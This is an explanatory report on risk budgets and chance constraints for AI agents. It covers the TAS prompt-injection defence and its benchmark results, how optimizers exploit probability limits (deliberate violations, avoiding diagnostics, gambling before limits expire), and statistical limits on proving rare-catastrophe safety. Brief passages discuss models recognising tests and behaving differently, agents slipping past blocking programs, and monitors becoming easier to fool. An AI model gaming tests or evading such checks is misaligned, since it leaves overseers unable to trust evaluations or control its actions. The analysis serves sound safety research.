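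In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give each workflow a risk budget of 20 points. Their system, TAS, scores each step with a set of rules and a language model that judges how dangerous the step looks. Before a step, TAS generates 200 possible outputs, scores them and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5 percent. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and lets the agent try another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe reply.

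Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four models against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, TAS lowered the average success rate from 77 to 45 percent for attacks in the user's own request, and from 49 to 30 percent for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 6.8 to 1.4 percent. With TAS, the agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as before but used 2.3 times as much computation.

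When Pan and colleagues removed the budget constraint, attacks in the user's request succeeded against Llama 3 70B 87.75 percent of the time, the same rate as with no defence. So the constraint clearly matters, but we can't tell from this comparison whether a running total works better than a fixed limit on each step.

### What a limit on points or expected harm allows

The accounts differ in what they limit, even if every charge is correct:

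| Method | What the account adds up | Limit used in tests | What stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe | 5% per episode | Probability of catastrophe |
| Huang and colleagues | Probability of collision | 1% or one in a million per task | Probability of collision |
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Money at risk | $250,000 per trading day | Recorded exposure |
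| Zhang and colleagues | Failure probability times severity | 0.08 per task | Expected harm of unchecked actions |
| Pan and colleagues | Danger scores | 20 points per workflow | Total score |

If the worst outcome has a severity of 1, an expected-harm budget also limits the probability of that outcome. A budget of 0.08 allows a probability of up to 8 percent. Keeping the probability within one in 10,000 would require a budget of 0.0001, which is 800 times smaller.

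TAS points have no such conversion. By its rules alone, a harmless-looking read uses 0.4 points, so 50 reads use up the 20-point budget even if none of them could cause a catastrophe. An irreversible action in the most dangerous class uses at least 26.4 points and exceeds the budget at once. The scores may rank actions sensibly, but nothing links 20 points to a probability of one in 100 or one in a million. Two actions with the same score can carry very different risks of catastrophe.

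The measured attack success rates are also far above the limits a catastrophe budget would need. GPT-5.2's rate on AgentDojo is 1.4 percent per attacked task, about 140 times a total risk limit of one in 10,000. Most tasks face no attack, and most successful attacks would not cause a catastrophe. Suppose that only one message in a million contains an attack and only one successful attack in a million causes a catastrophe. At a success rate of 1.4 percent, the risk per message is 1.4 × 10^-14. Over a trillion messages a year, the total risk is about 1.4 percent, still about 140 times the limit.

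## How an optimizer behaves under a probability limit

A valid risk account keeps the probability of catastrophe within δ, but the system can still choose which risks to take within that limit. An *optimizer*, a system that picks the most valuable policy the limit allows, will take risks where it gains the most from them. Several of the effects below follow from mathematics alone, and some appear in simulations, but there is hardly any evidence yet from language-model agents.

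### Using all of the permitted risk

In the first patch example, the risk limit δ was one in a million. Deploying the patch immediately had a value of 100 and a risk of 3 in a million, while testing it first had a value of 90 and a risk of 0.5 in a million. If the agent must pick one policy, it tests first. But if it can choose at random, it does better by deploying immediately 20 percent of the time. The risk is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 in a million, exactly the limit, and the average value rises to 92.

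More generally, an optimizer leaves part of its risk limit δ unused only if no riskier policy has a higher value. If one does, the optimizer can switch to it with some small probability, which raises the average value and still respects the limit. Schmid and colleagues prove that the best policy under a joint constraint never needs to mix more than two non-random policies. Their algorithm sets the mixing probabilities so that the probability of staying safe exactly equals the required level, which leaves no margin for errors in the risk estimate.

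Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, describe the same behaviour in product design. One design meets all the safety requirements with exactly the required probability, and another always meets them but costs a penny more. An optimizer under a chance constraint always selects the cheaper design, and the engineer may never learn about the other one. Yet a court can hold a company liable for an injury that a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented.

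Their remedy is to maximize the probability that the product meets both its requirements and an uncertain performance target. Suppose the cheaper design costs $100 and just meets the required probability of 99 percent, and the highest cost customers will accept is equally likely to be any amount from $50 to $150. The cheaper design then succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5 percent. The safe design, which always meets the requirements and costs $100.01, succeeds with probability 49.99 percent. It remains the better choice until it costs 50 cents more than the cheaper one.

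Taken literally, this rule treats a missed price target as no less bad than a safety failure, so it doesn't suit catastrophes. An operator can instead keep δ and subtract the expected harm from the value of the work, as in Barrington's theory. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10 million points, testing the patch first is worth 85 points and deploying it at once is worth 70, so the agent gains nothing by mixing the two.

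### Ignoring how bad a violation is

Suppose an operator limits the probability of losing more than $1 million to 1 percent. Two plans each have exactly a 1 percent chance of such a loss, but one would lose $2 million and the other $200 million. Both satisfy the constraint, so the optimizer chooses the plan that could lose $200 million if its work is worth even a dollar more.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. Over the worst 1 percent, the average is $2 million for the first plan and $200 million for the second, so a $10 million cap would rule out only the second. Over the worst 5 percent, only one case in five involves a loss, so the averages fall to $0.4 million and $40 million.

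Conditional value at risk is less helpful for very rare events. If the chosen share of worst cases is larger than the probability of any loss, the measure equals the expected loss divided by that share. Over the worst 5 percent, a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths gets the same score as a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight million. To distinguish the two, an operator would have to average over a far smaller share of cases, for which there are no data. Setting a separate probability limit for each level of severity, as the Dutch nuclear rules do, is simpler.

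A chance constraint also places no limit on what happens after the first violation. For example, an agent with a limit on the probability of leaking any customer record would have no reason to protect the remaining records after leaking one.

Penalizing every unsafe time step can cause a different problem, in which the optimizer chooses a policy that is more likely to fail. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies over three time steps. The first has a 10 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and, if it does, stays unsafe for all three. The second has a 20 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. With a penalty of 1 per unsafe step, the expected penalties are 0.3 and 0.2, so the optimizer prefers the second policy even though it is twice as likely to fail. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping the limit on the first violation and adding a fixed rule for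 what follows, such as handing control to a person.

### Avoiding information

Suppose an agent can run a job worth 100 points that has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. It can first read a diagnostic without losing any points. The diagnostic shows a warning 20 percent of the time. The risk is 5 percent if a warning appears and zero otherwise, so the average risk is 0.2 × 5 percent, or 1 percent.

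| Limit | Without the diagnostic | With the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% after each signal | Value 100, risk 1% | Value 80, risk 0% |
| 1% on the whole plan | Value 100, risk 1% | Value 100, risk 1% |
| 0.5% on the whole plan | Value 50, risk 0.5% | Value 90, risk 0.5% |

If the limit applies again after each signal, the agent has to stop whenever it sees a warning. Reading the diagnostic loses it 20 points on average, so it would sacrifice up to 20 points to avoid reading it. If it doesn't read the diagnostic, the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent instead of zero.

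In *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, Pozzi, Malings and Minca study this problem for managers of buildings and other structures. They prove that free information never lowers the expected value of an unconstrained decision, since the manager can always ignore it. But if a regulation forces the manager to repair a structure once its estimated probability of failure passes a threshold, the manager can no longer ignore bad news. The manager may then rationally refuse a free inspection or even pay to prevent one.

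The same regulation can make nearly useless information valuable. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the estimated risk is 1.001 percent, so the agent may not run its job. A test that is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.999 or 1.003 percent barely changes the estimate, but it gives the agent a 50 percent chance of being allowed to run the job. If the job is worth 100 points, the agent would give up as many as 50 points for the test.

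Pozzi and colleagues mention an environmental clean-up whose managers took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can create a similar incentive, because it usually punishes people more severely for taking a risk knowingly than for failing to notice it. An AI company that must pause whenever an evaluation shows too much risk would likewise have a reason to run fewer evaluations.

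A limit set in advance on the whole plan removes the incentive to avoid information. The agent can read the diagnostic and run the job whatever the result, with a total risk of 1 percent. If the limit is 0.5 percent, reading the diagnostic becomes worth 40 points, because the agent could otherwise run the job only half the time. After reading it, the agent can run the job every time there is no warning and half the time when there is one.

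The drawback is that the agent may knowingly run a job with a 5 percent risk. An operator who finds this unacceptable can keep the limit after each signal and require the diagnostic.

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which sample information has a negative value under a chance constraint and perfect information has an even lower value. Operations researchers have debated this problem since then. The same ordering appears in a simple case where a heating-oil company must meet demand with at least 90 percent probability. One winter in ten is severe. An ordinary stock costs $10 million, and a stock large enough for a severe winter costs $110 million.

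The company's average cost rises as its forecast improves. Without a forecast, it can buy the ordinary stock every year. With a perfect forecast, it has to buy the large stock whenever a severe winter is coming, which raises its average cost to $20 million. A forecast that identifies only half of the severe winters, with no false alarms, raises the average cost to $15 million.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints to stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner puts a price on correcting each shortfall. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and they called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

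Jagannathan tried to resolve the dilemma in 1985 by adding a utility function, which assigns a numerical value to each outcome. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objected that this creates a different problem, so information behaving normally there does not refute Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained problem. According to Bordley and Pollock, Nau's alternative is to maximize expected utility.

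Pricing shortfalls or maximizing utility gives information a sensible value, but both give up the hard limit, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk. The heating-oil company can avoid this dilemma and keep the limit by applying the 90 percent requirement to its whole plan before the forecast arrives. However, it can then buy the ordinary stock even when it expects a severe winter, which may be tolerable for heating oil but is much harder to accept when the failure is a catastrophe.

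### Changing the plan midway

A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is acceptable at the start but not later, or the reverse. A plan to read the diagnostic and run the job regardless has a 1 percent risk at the start. After a warning, the risk rises to 5 percent, so a 1 percent limit applied at that point would forbid the agent from finishing the plan. The agent might then have to stop halfway, as with the partly upgraded electricity grid.

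The reverse can also happen. As in the refund problem, a two-stage job may exceed the limit at the start, but a new limit would allow the second stage once the first has finished without causing harm.

These reversals occur because a probability judged at the start averages over everything that might happen later. Schmid and colleagues likewise measure safety over many runs from the same starting point. A policy can meet their limit on average even if its risk is far above the limit in some of the situations it reaches.

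An operator can avoid reversals by deciding in advance how much risk the agent may take after each possible observation. The average of these amounts must stay within the limit. In the diagnostic example, the operator could allow a 5 percent risk after a warning and none otherwise, for an average of 1 percent. If the operator will not accept more than 2 percent in any situation, the agent may run the job after only 40 percent of warnings. The agent's average value is then 88, and the total risk is 0.4 percent.

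A fixed penalty for catastrophe also makes plans consistent. Schmid and colleagues adjust such a penalty until the resulting policy meets the limit. For each penalty, they calculate the best action in every situation by working backwards from the final step, so a plan that is best at the start stays best later. In the diagnostic example, running the job after a warning gains 100 points at a 5 percent risk, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is below 2,000 points, whether the agent decides before or after seeing the warning. But if someone recalculates the penalty midway to meet a new limit, the inconsistency returns.

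### Violating the constraint on purpose

Suppose the probability limit δ is 1 percent, the best safe policy is worth 90 points, and another policy is worth 200 but is certain to cause the forbidden event. An optimizer can follow the second policy in 1 percent of its runs, which raises the average value to 91.1 and keeps the total risk at exactly 1 percent. The constraint does not distinguish these deliberate violations from accidents with the same probability. A ban on random choices would not help much, because the agent could base its decision on the last two digits of the time.

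Schmid and colleagues warn that even an optimal policy may sometimes need to violate safety constraints intentionally. When every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the policy may choose an action that is likely to cause a violation. They consider their formula suitable for tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which safety no longer matters after a violation. After a catastrophe, the task can't restart from the same state, and safety still matters.

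One remedy is to give no credit for work in a run that ends in a violation, as Bordley and Pollock's ranking of outcomes does. The mixed policy then averages 89.1 points, less than the safe policy's 90. However, a policy that earns 200 points when it succeeds and causes the event half the time would still average 100, so the optimizer would follow it in 2 percent of its runs. Adding a limit on the risk of each action to the joint limit would prevent both mixed policies if it applied after the random choice, because it would rule out actions with a 50 or 100 percent risk, however rarely the agent chose them.

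In Schmid and colleagues' fishery simulation, two methods produced deliberate safety violations. When the stock was already in danger, their exact method tried to catch whatever fish remained. The older method, which penalizes every unsafe time step, avoided penalties until near the end and then crashed the population to increase the catch.

### Gambling near the end

The older method's behaviour makes sense if nothing after the 100th time step counts. An optimizer likewise has no reason to save permitted risk that is about to expire. An agent with a permitted risk of 2 in 100,000 left in the last hour of the year would use all of it to gain one cent. Subtracting the expected harm from the value of every action prevents this too.

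An optimizer may also gain by delaying harm until after the period the limit covers. If the limit covers only blackouts that occur this year, an agent could save money by postponing a repair, even if this makes a blackout likely next year. The agent no longer gains by doing this if each decision, including a decision to postpone, counts against the risk budget for any catastrophe it may ever cause.

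In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study a related kind of gambling. Their agent has a budget of a resource, such as money or a user's patience. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the agent has to stop when nothing is left. The agent can't lose more than it has, so if its budget is 10 and it incurs a loss of 100, it loses only 10, although its owner may have to bear the other 90.

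In the paper's example, an assistant can respond in three ways. Asking for more detail always gains 1 point of user satisfaction. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20. An extreme answer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 100.

| Answer | Average gain, full losses | Average gain, budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|
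| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent gives the moderate answer when its budget is large, but it gives the extreme answer when it has a budget of 10 and one round left, because it would lose only 10 points in either failure. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such agents maximize the ordinary average when their budget is large enough. With a small budget, they tend to play safe when many rounds remain and gamble when few do.

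Larger penalties for the worst outcome don't help, because the agent's loss is already capped at its budget. The owner can instead raise the reward for actions that cannot lead to that outcome, if there are any, or have the agent plan over a longer horizon.

The result only partly applies to a risk budget. In this model, the agent can take an action whose possible loss exceeds its balance, whereas Wang's governor blocks any action whose harm bound exceeds the remaining budget. But an AI system may discount the severity of a catastrophe if its own losses end when someone shuts it down.

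Jarne Ornia and colleagues also had five language models play a short game. The player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a certain gain of $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game ends when the money runs out. With three rounds, the average final balance is about $6.88 for gambling first and $6.50 for playing safe first. The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) gambled when they had time to think, but played safe when told to answer quickly. The other two played safe. With ten rounds, all five played safe.

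The researchers present these answers as an illustration, not as statistically significant results. The prompt also told the models to maximize their expected returns, so the answers show that some models could work out when gambling would raise those returns, not that they would gamble during ordinary work. It is still conjecture that language-model agents under a risk budget would avoid diagnostics, use up their risk allowance before it expires, or deliberately violate a constraint. The proofs assume an agent that finds the best policy, which current models do only approximately.

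## What a record without catastrophe can show

A risk account works only if its harm bounds are valid. The simplest evidence for a harm bound is experience, since a system that has taken many actions without a catastrophe probably has a low per-action risk. The estimate of that risk depends on the length of the record and on what people believed before it began.

### The rule of three

Suppose n independent actions each carry the same risk p. They all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). If p were large, a clean record would be unlikely, so we can rule out every p for which that probability is below 5 percent. The largest p that remains is given by:

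> e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. Establishing a bound of 10^-9 per action therefore takes about three billion actions without a failure, and these must be representative of the actions the system will take later.

ChatGPT's users send 18 billion messages a week, or three billion in about 28 hours. If each message carried a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe within those 28 hours would be 95 percent. A trial in real use long enough to rule out such a risk would therefore probably cause the catastrophe if the risk were real. The operator has to collect the evidence in a sandbox or a simulation, where a failure does no harm.

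The total risk limit δ requires an even longer record because it covers the whole horizon. To show in this way that the next N actions carry a total risk of at most δ, the operator needs about 3N/δ past actions without a catastrophe. If δ is one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 past actions for every future one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95 percent" describes the test. If the risk were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring. This does not mean that the risk is below the bound with 95 percent probability. To calculate that probability, we need a *prior*, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the record began.

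### An even chance of doubling the record

A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n clean actions is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of 2n clean actions is likewise 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of n more clean actions after n have gone well:

> P(n more clean actions | n clean actions) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

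After a billion actions without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through another billion without one is about one half. If the operator wants to keep the total risk within one in 10,000, the record supports only about 100,000 more actions.

This prior is too pessimistic for most purposes, since it gives the first action a 50 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. A more optimistic prior gives a lower estimate of the risk, but much of that estimate then comes from the prior. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same even chance for software that runs continuously. An observer with no prior knowledge who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but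 will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in that even chance before the test starts.

Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's first ten model versions all turned out to be safe, the eleventh would therefore have a one in 12 chance of being unsafe. They consider even this optimistic, since it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

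### How long the tests would take

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software directly in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a requirement that the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight be at most 10^-9. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10^10 hours. A tester would need to see at least one failure to estimate the rate, and the table gives the expected wait for it.

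| Copies tested at once | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so the record of earlier versions might show how fast the software is improving. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

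Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

Unlike flight computers, AI models are easy to copy. Testing a million copies at once would cut the test time in the first line of the table to about 14 months. Butler and Finelli also found that testing becomes feasible for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. An agent that makes one irreversible decision a month might be such a system, if testers could simulate the decision realistically. They would also have to judge whether each decision was right, which may take far longer than making it.

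The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard's writers recognise such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Certifiers of airliner software instead accept evidence of good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini think this evidence falls far short of the assurance needed, and would rather design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software that much.

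### The least favourable prior

Testing alone is not enough, so the estimate must also rely on a prior, but hardly anyone can justify a full probability distribution for an unknown risk. An engineer might defend the claim "I am 90 percent sure that the risk is below one in ten billion" and have no view on how the probability is spread above or below that figure. Choosing a convenient curve to fill the gap adds unchecked assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain no failures.

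*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by considering every prior that fits the stated beliefs and using the one that gives the worst answer. Suppose the engineer has confidence θ that the risk is at most ε, and wants to know how probable it is, after n clean actions, that the risk is at most some looser target p. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. When there have been no failures, one point is at ε and the other is just above p. The good systems are then as bad as the stated belief allows, which makes their clean record as unimpressive as possible. The bad systems only just miss the target, so they are as likely as possible to get through the test. The resulting confidence is:

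> θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives figures for driverless cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death under the ordinary method, the rule of three. Someone who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than that rate needs only 69 million such miles.

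The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. A fleet that only just missed the target would still have about an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the drive is a weak test. It only has to raise the odds that the fleet meets the target from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

### Extending operation step by step

A chance constraint limits the probability of catastrophe over a definite horizon, so an operator needs a prediction for that horizon and not only confidence about p. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate the worst-case probability of an accident in the next period of use. The operator first runs the system on a small scale. As the accident-free record grows, the predicted risk stays acceptable for a longer period, and the operator expands use within that period. Rushby and colleagues describe aircraft certifiers who work in a similar way, looking about six months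 ahead at a time.

Suppose a company is 99 percent sure that its agent can never cause the catastrophe, and has no idea how high the per-action risk is if it can. The agent has taken a million actions without a catastrophe and is about to take another million. As in Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation for cars, the worst case is an intermediate risk, here about seven in ten million per action. A dangerous agent then has an even chance of surviving the first million actions and an even chance of failing in the second. The probability of a catastrophe in the second million is then:

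> (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.25 percent

With the uniform prior, the same record left a risk of 50 percent. If δ is one in 10,000, the company can take only about 27,000 more actions before it has to stop and recalculate. Those actions would lengthen the record by 2.7 percent, and doubling the record would take 26 such steps. If each step had a new limit of one in 10,000, the limits would add up to 0.26 percent, so the company has to count the risk of every step against the same budget.

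The calculation assumes that the agent does not change, that its risk per action is constant and independent from one action to the next, and that future actions resemble past ones. It also assumes that the company has good grounds for being 99 percent sure. If the company were 90 percent sure, it could take only about 2,500 more actions instead of 27,000.

Bishop and colleagues also allow the belief to be that the risk is very small instead of zero, which changes little over a short horizon. If the company is 99 percent sure that the risk is at most 10^-12 per action, a million actions add at most one in a million to the total. But the method keeps treating the risk as if it equaled the stated bound, however long the record becomes. If the initial bound is one in 1,000, a billion clean actions would not bring the forecast below that, so the operator needs other evidence to tighten the bound.

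Their own examples use looser limits. If initial confidence is 80 percent and the required chance of no accident is 90 percent, past use supports about three times as much future use. A test could then run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months would support about 39 more, or a little over four months for nine cars.

Growth uses up this allowance faster. At the same ratio, a month of use without a catastrophe supports three months at constant traffic, but only about nine days if traffic rises tenfold. AI companies can expand much faster than carmakers because releasing a model to more customers requires no new factory. The people exposed in the first stages also bear the risk before there is much evidence about it.

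### Why a catastrophe is harder to rule out

Most failures can be counted. If a fleet of cars has 30 fatal crashes in three billion miles, its rate is close to one per 100 million miles, and the manufacturer can see whether an update lowers it. Catastrophes can't be counted this way, because the count stays at zero until the first one ends the record.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 10 percent or zero. At 10 percent, humanity would have only a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50 years, so a distant observer who saw it survive would strongly favour zero. But anyone alive after 50 years would observe survival at either level of risk.

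*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this gap in the safety case for the RHIC collider five years after the collider started running. The case had relied partly on the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap and still put the risk below 10^-12 a year, but their correction depends on a contested kind of reasoning and a complex model of how fast planets form. The gap doesn't arise for catastrophes that leave witnesses, such as a months-long blackout.

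Changing conditions also weaken the record. Testing a car only in summer shows little about how it will perform in winter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use failures in one environment to predict reliability in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record can contribute when a driverless car moves to a new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84 to about 90 percent. More evidence from the old setting would have added almost nothing, because doubt about whether the two settings were alike limited how far confidence could rise.

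*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have extended conservative inference to vehicles that have changed, by assuming that the change is an improvement. An AI developer who used this approach would have to justify that assumption for each new version, including versions with new abilities.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a dangerous model recognises 99.9 percent of its tests and behaves well in those. Three billion clean tests then include only three million that could have exposed it, so they support a bound of one in a million instead of one in a billion. If it recognises every test, they support no bound. Testers would have to know the recognition rate to correct for it, and that rate is hard to measure when the model behaves well in every test it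 recognises.

The incidents of 2026 show that test conditions can change what agents do. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack and in AISI's cybersecurity test had tasks that were impossible or seemed so, which probably made them behave worse than they would in ordinary use. That is a reason to doubt that test results carry over to ordinary use, but it is not evidence that a model has hidden a dangerous disposition because it noticed it was being tested.

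### When the argument itself may be wrong

An operator could try to avoid these problems with a theoretical argument that the catastrophe is nearly impossible. But such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

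Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. A smaller stated figure would barely change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a newer machine near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two chances of one in 1,000, the corrected risk would still be one in a million.

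Ord and colleagues think that one in 1,000, if anything, underestimates how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. One of the RHIC safety studies reached its conclusion in about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, experts who knew the stakes expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

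Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is one in a billion, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because nearly any other value is higher. They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the stated figure should stand, the estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

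The correction's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea how to make one. Many flaws are harmless, and if this risk were also one in a billion, the correction would change nothing. But the correction does force an operator to state how dangerous the system would seem without the argument. This is easy to judge for dropping a pencil, but nobody has a long history to draw on for a new kind of AI system.

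A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk left by possible flaws in the first. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe would then be one in 1,000, this possibility adds only 10^-9 to the total risk. A later study of black holes at the LHC combined three arguments in this way: that the black holes would decay, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would long ago have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

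If one in a billion is the risk per action, a flaw in the argument for that figure would affect every action, so the operator should not multiply the corrected figure of one in a million by the number of actions. Over a million actions, the stated risk adds up to 0.1 percent, and the possible flaw adds at most another 0.1 percent.

### Near misses and precursor events

Several things usually have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and some of them happen often enough to be counted. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to the catastrophe but did not. The risk from one kind of precursor is the probability that it occurs multiplied by the probability that it then leads to the catastrophe.

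Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's only backup 100 times in ten million actions, or about once in 100,000, and a separate program blocks it every time. Testers then stage 30,000 more attempts, and the program blocks all of them, so by the rule of three it fails on at most about one attempt in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk of at most about one in a billion per action. Reaching the same bound by testing for the catastrophe directly would have taken about three billion actions without one.

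The multiplication is valid only if the staged attempts resemble the real ones. If 1 percent of real attempts come from an agent that has found a way past the program, the program fails in at least 1 percent of real attempts, and the risk is at least one in ten million, a hundred times the estimate. No number of staged attempts would reveal this if the testers did not know the trick. The estimate also covers only one route to catastrophe, and leaves out any catastrophe that arrives without warning, such as one caused by a model that behaves well until it can succeed.

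Records of driverless cars show that precursors are hard to interpret. Companies log every *disengagement*, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues accept predictions of future disengagements as an aid to planning, but argue that safety claims should not be based on a falling trend. Disengagements could become less frequent because the software has improved or because drivers have become slower to intervene. Similarly, an AI company could record fewer near misses because its model had become safer or because its monitors had become easier to fool.

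Data on precursors can refute a safety claim more easily than confirm it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. If a company claims that its agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in a billion actions, three attempts in a million actions are enough to reject the claim. If the claim is true, a million actions will almost certainly include no attempts, but that result would also be quite likely if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

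Near misses also let engineers remove a fault before it does serious damage. Aviation has required airlines to report severe incidents for decades, and accident rates have fallen over that time. Bishop and colleagues say the expected benefit can be large, citing a result that the total number of accidents over a system's life has an upper bound if each accident or near miss gives engineers some chance of finding and removing the defect behind it. They warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may not reliably lower the risk, and could make it fluctuate instead. After retraining a model to stop one kind of near miss, a developer therefore has to test for both new faults and the old one.

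## Estimating rare failures of language models

Counting failures works no better for an AI model than for a reactor, but testers can also copy the model, read its weights (the numbers set by training) and see how close it came to giving other answers. *Low-probability estimation* uses this information to estimate a *tail probability*, the probability of an event so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it.

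### What weights and output probabilities add

Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would almost certainly see none if the true rate were 10^-20. If the tester sees no failures, the rule of three gives the same upper bound on the failure rate in both cases, three in a million.

Testers can use a language model's output probabilities to measure much rarer failures than they could find by sampling answers. Before choosing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens. The model would normally begin with a refusal, so it assigns the first token a probability of one in a million, and it assigns each of the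 other nine a probability of 50 percent. The answer then has a probability of about 2 × 10^-9. Testers can calculate this with one pass through the model, but they would need about 500 million attempts on average to see the answer by sampling.

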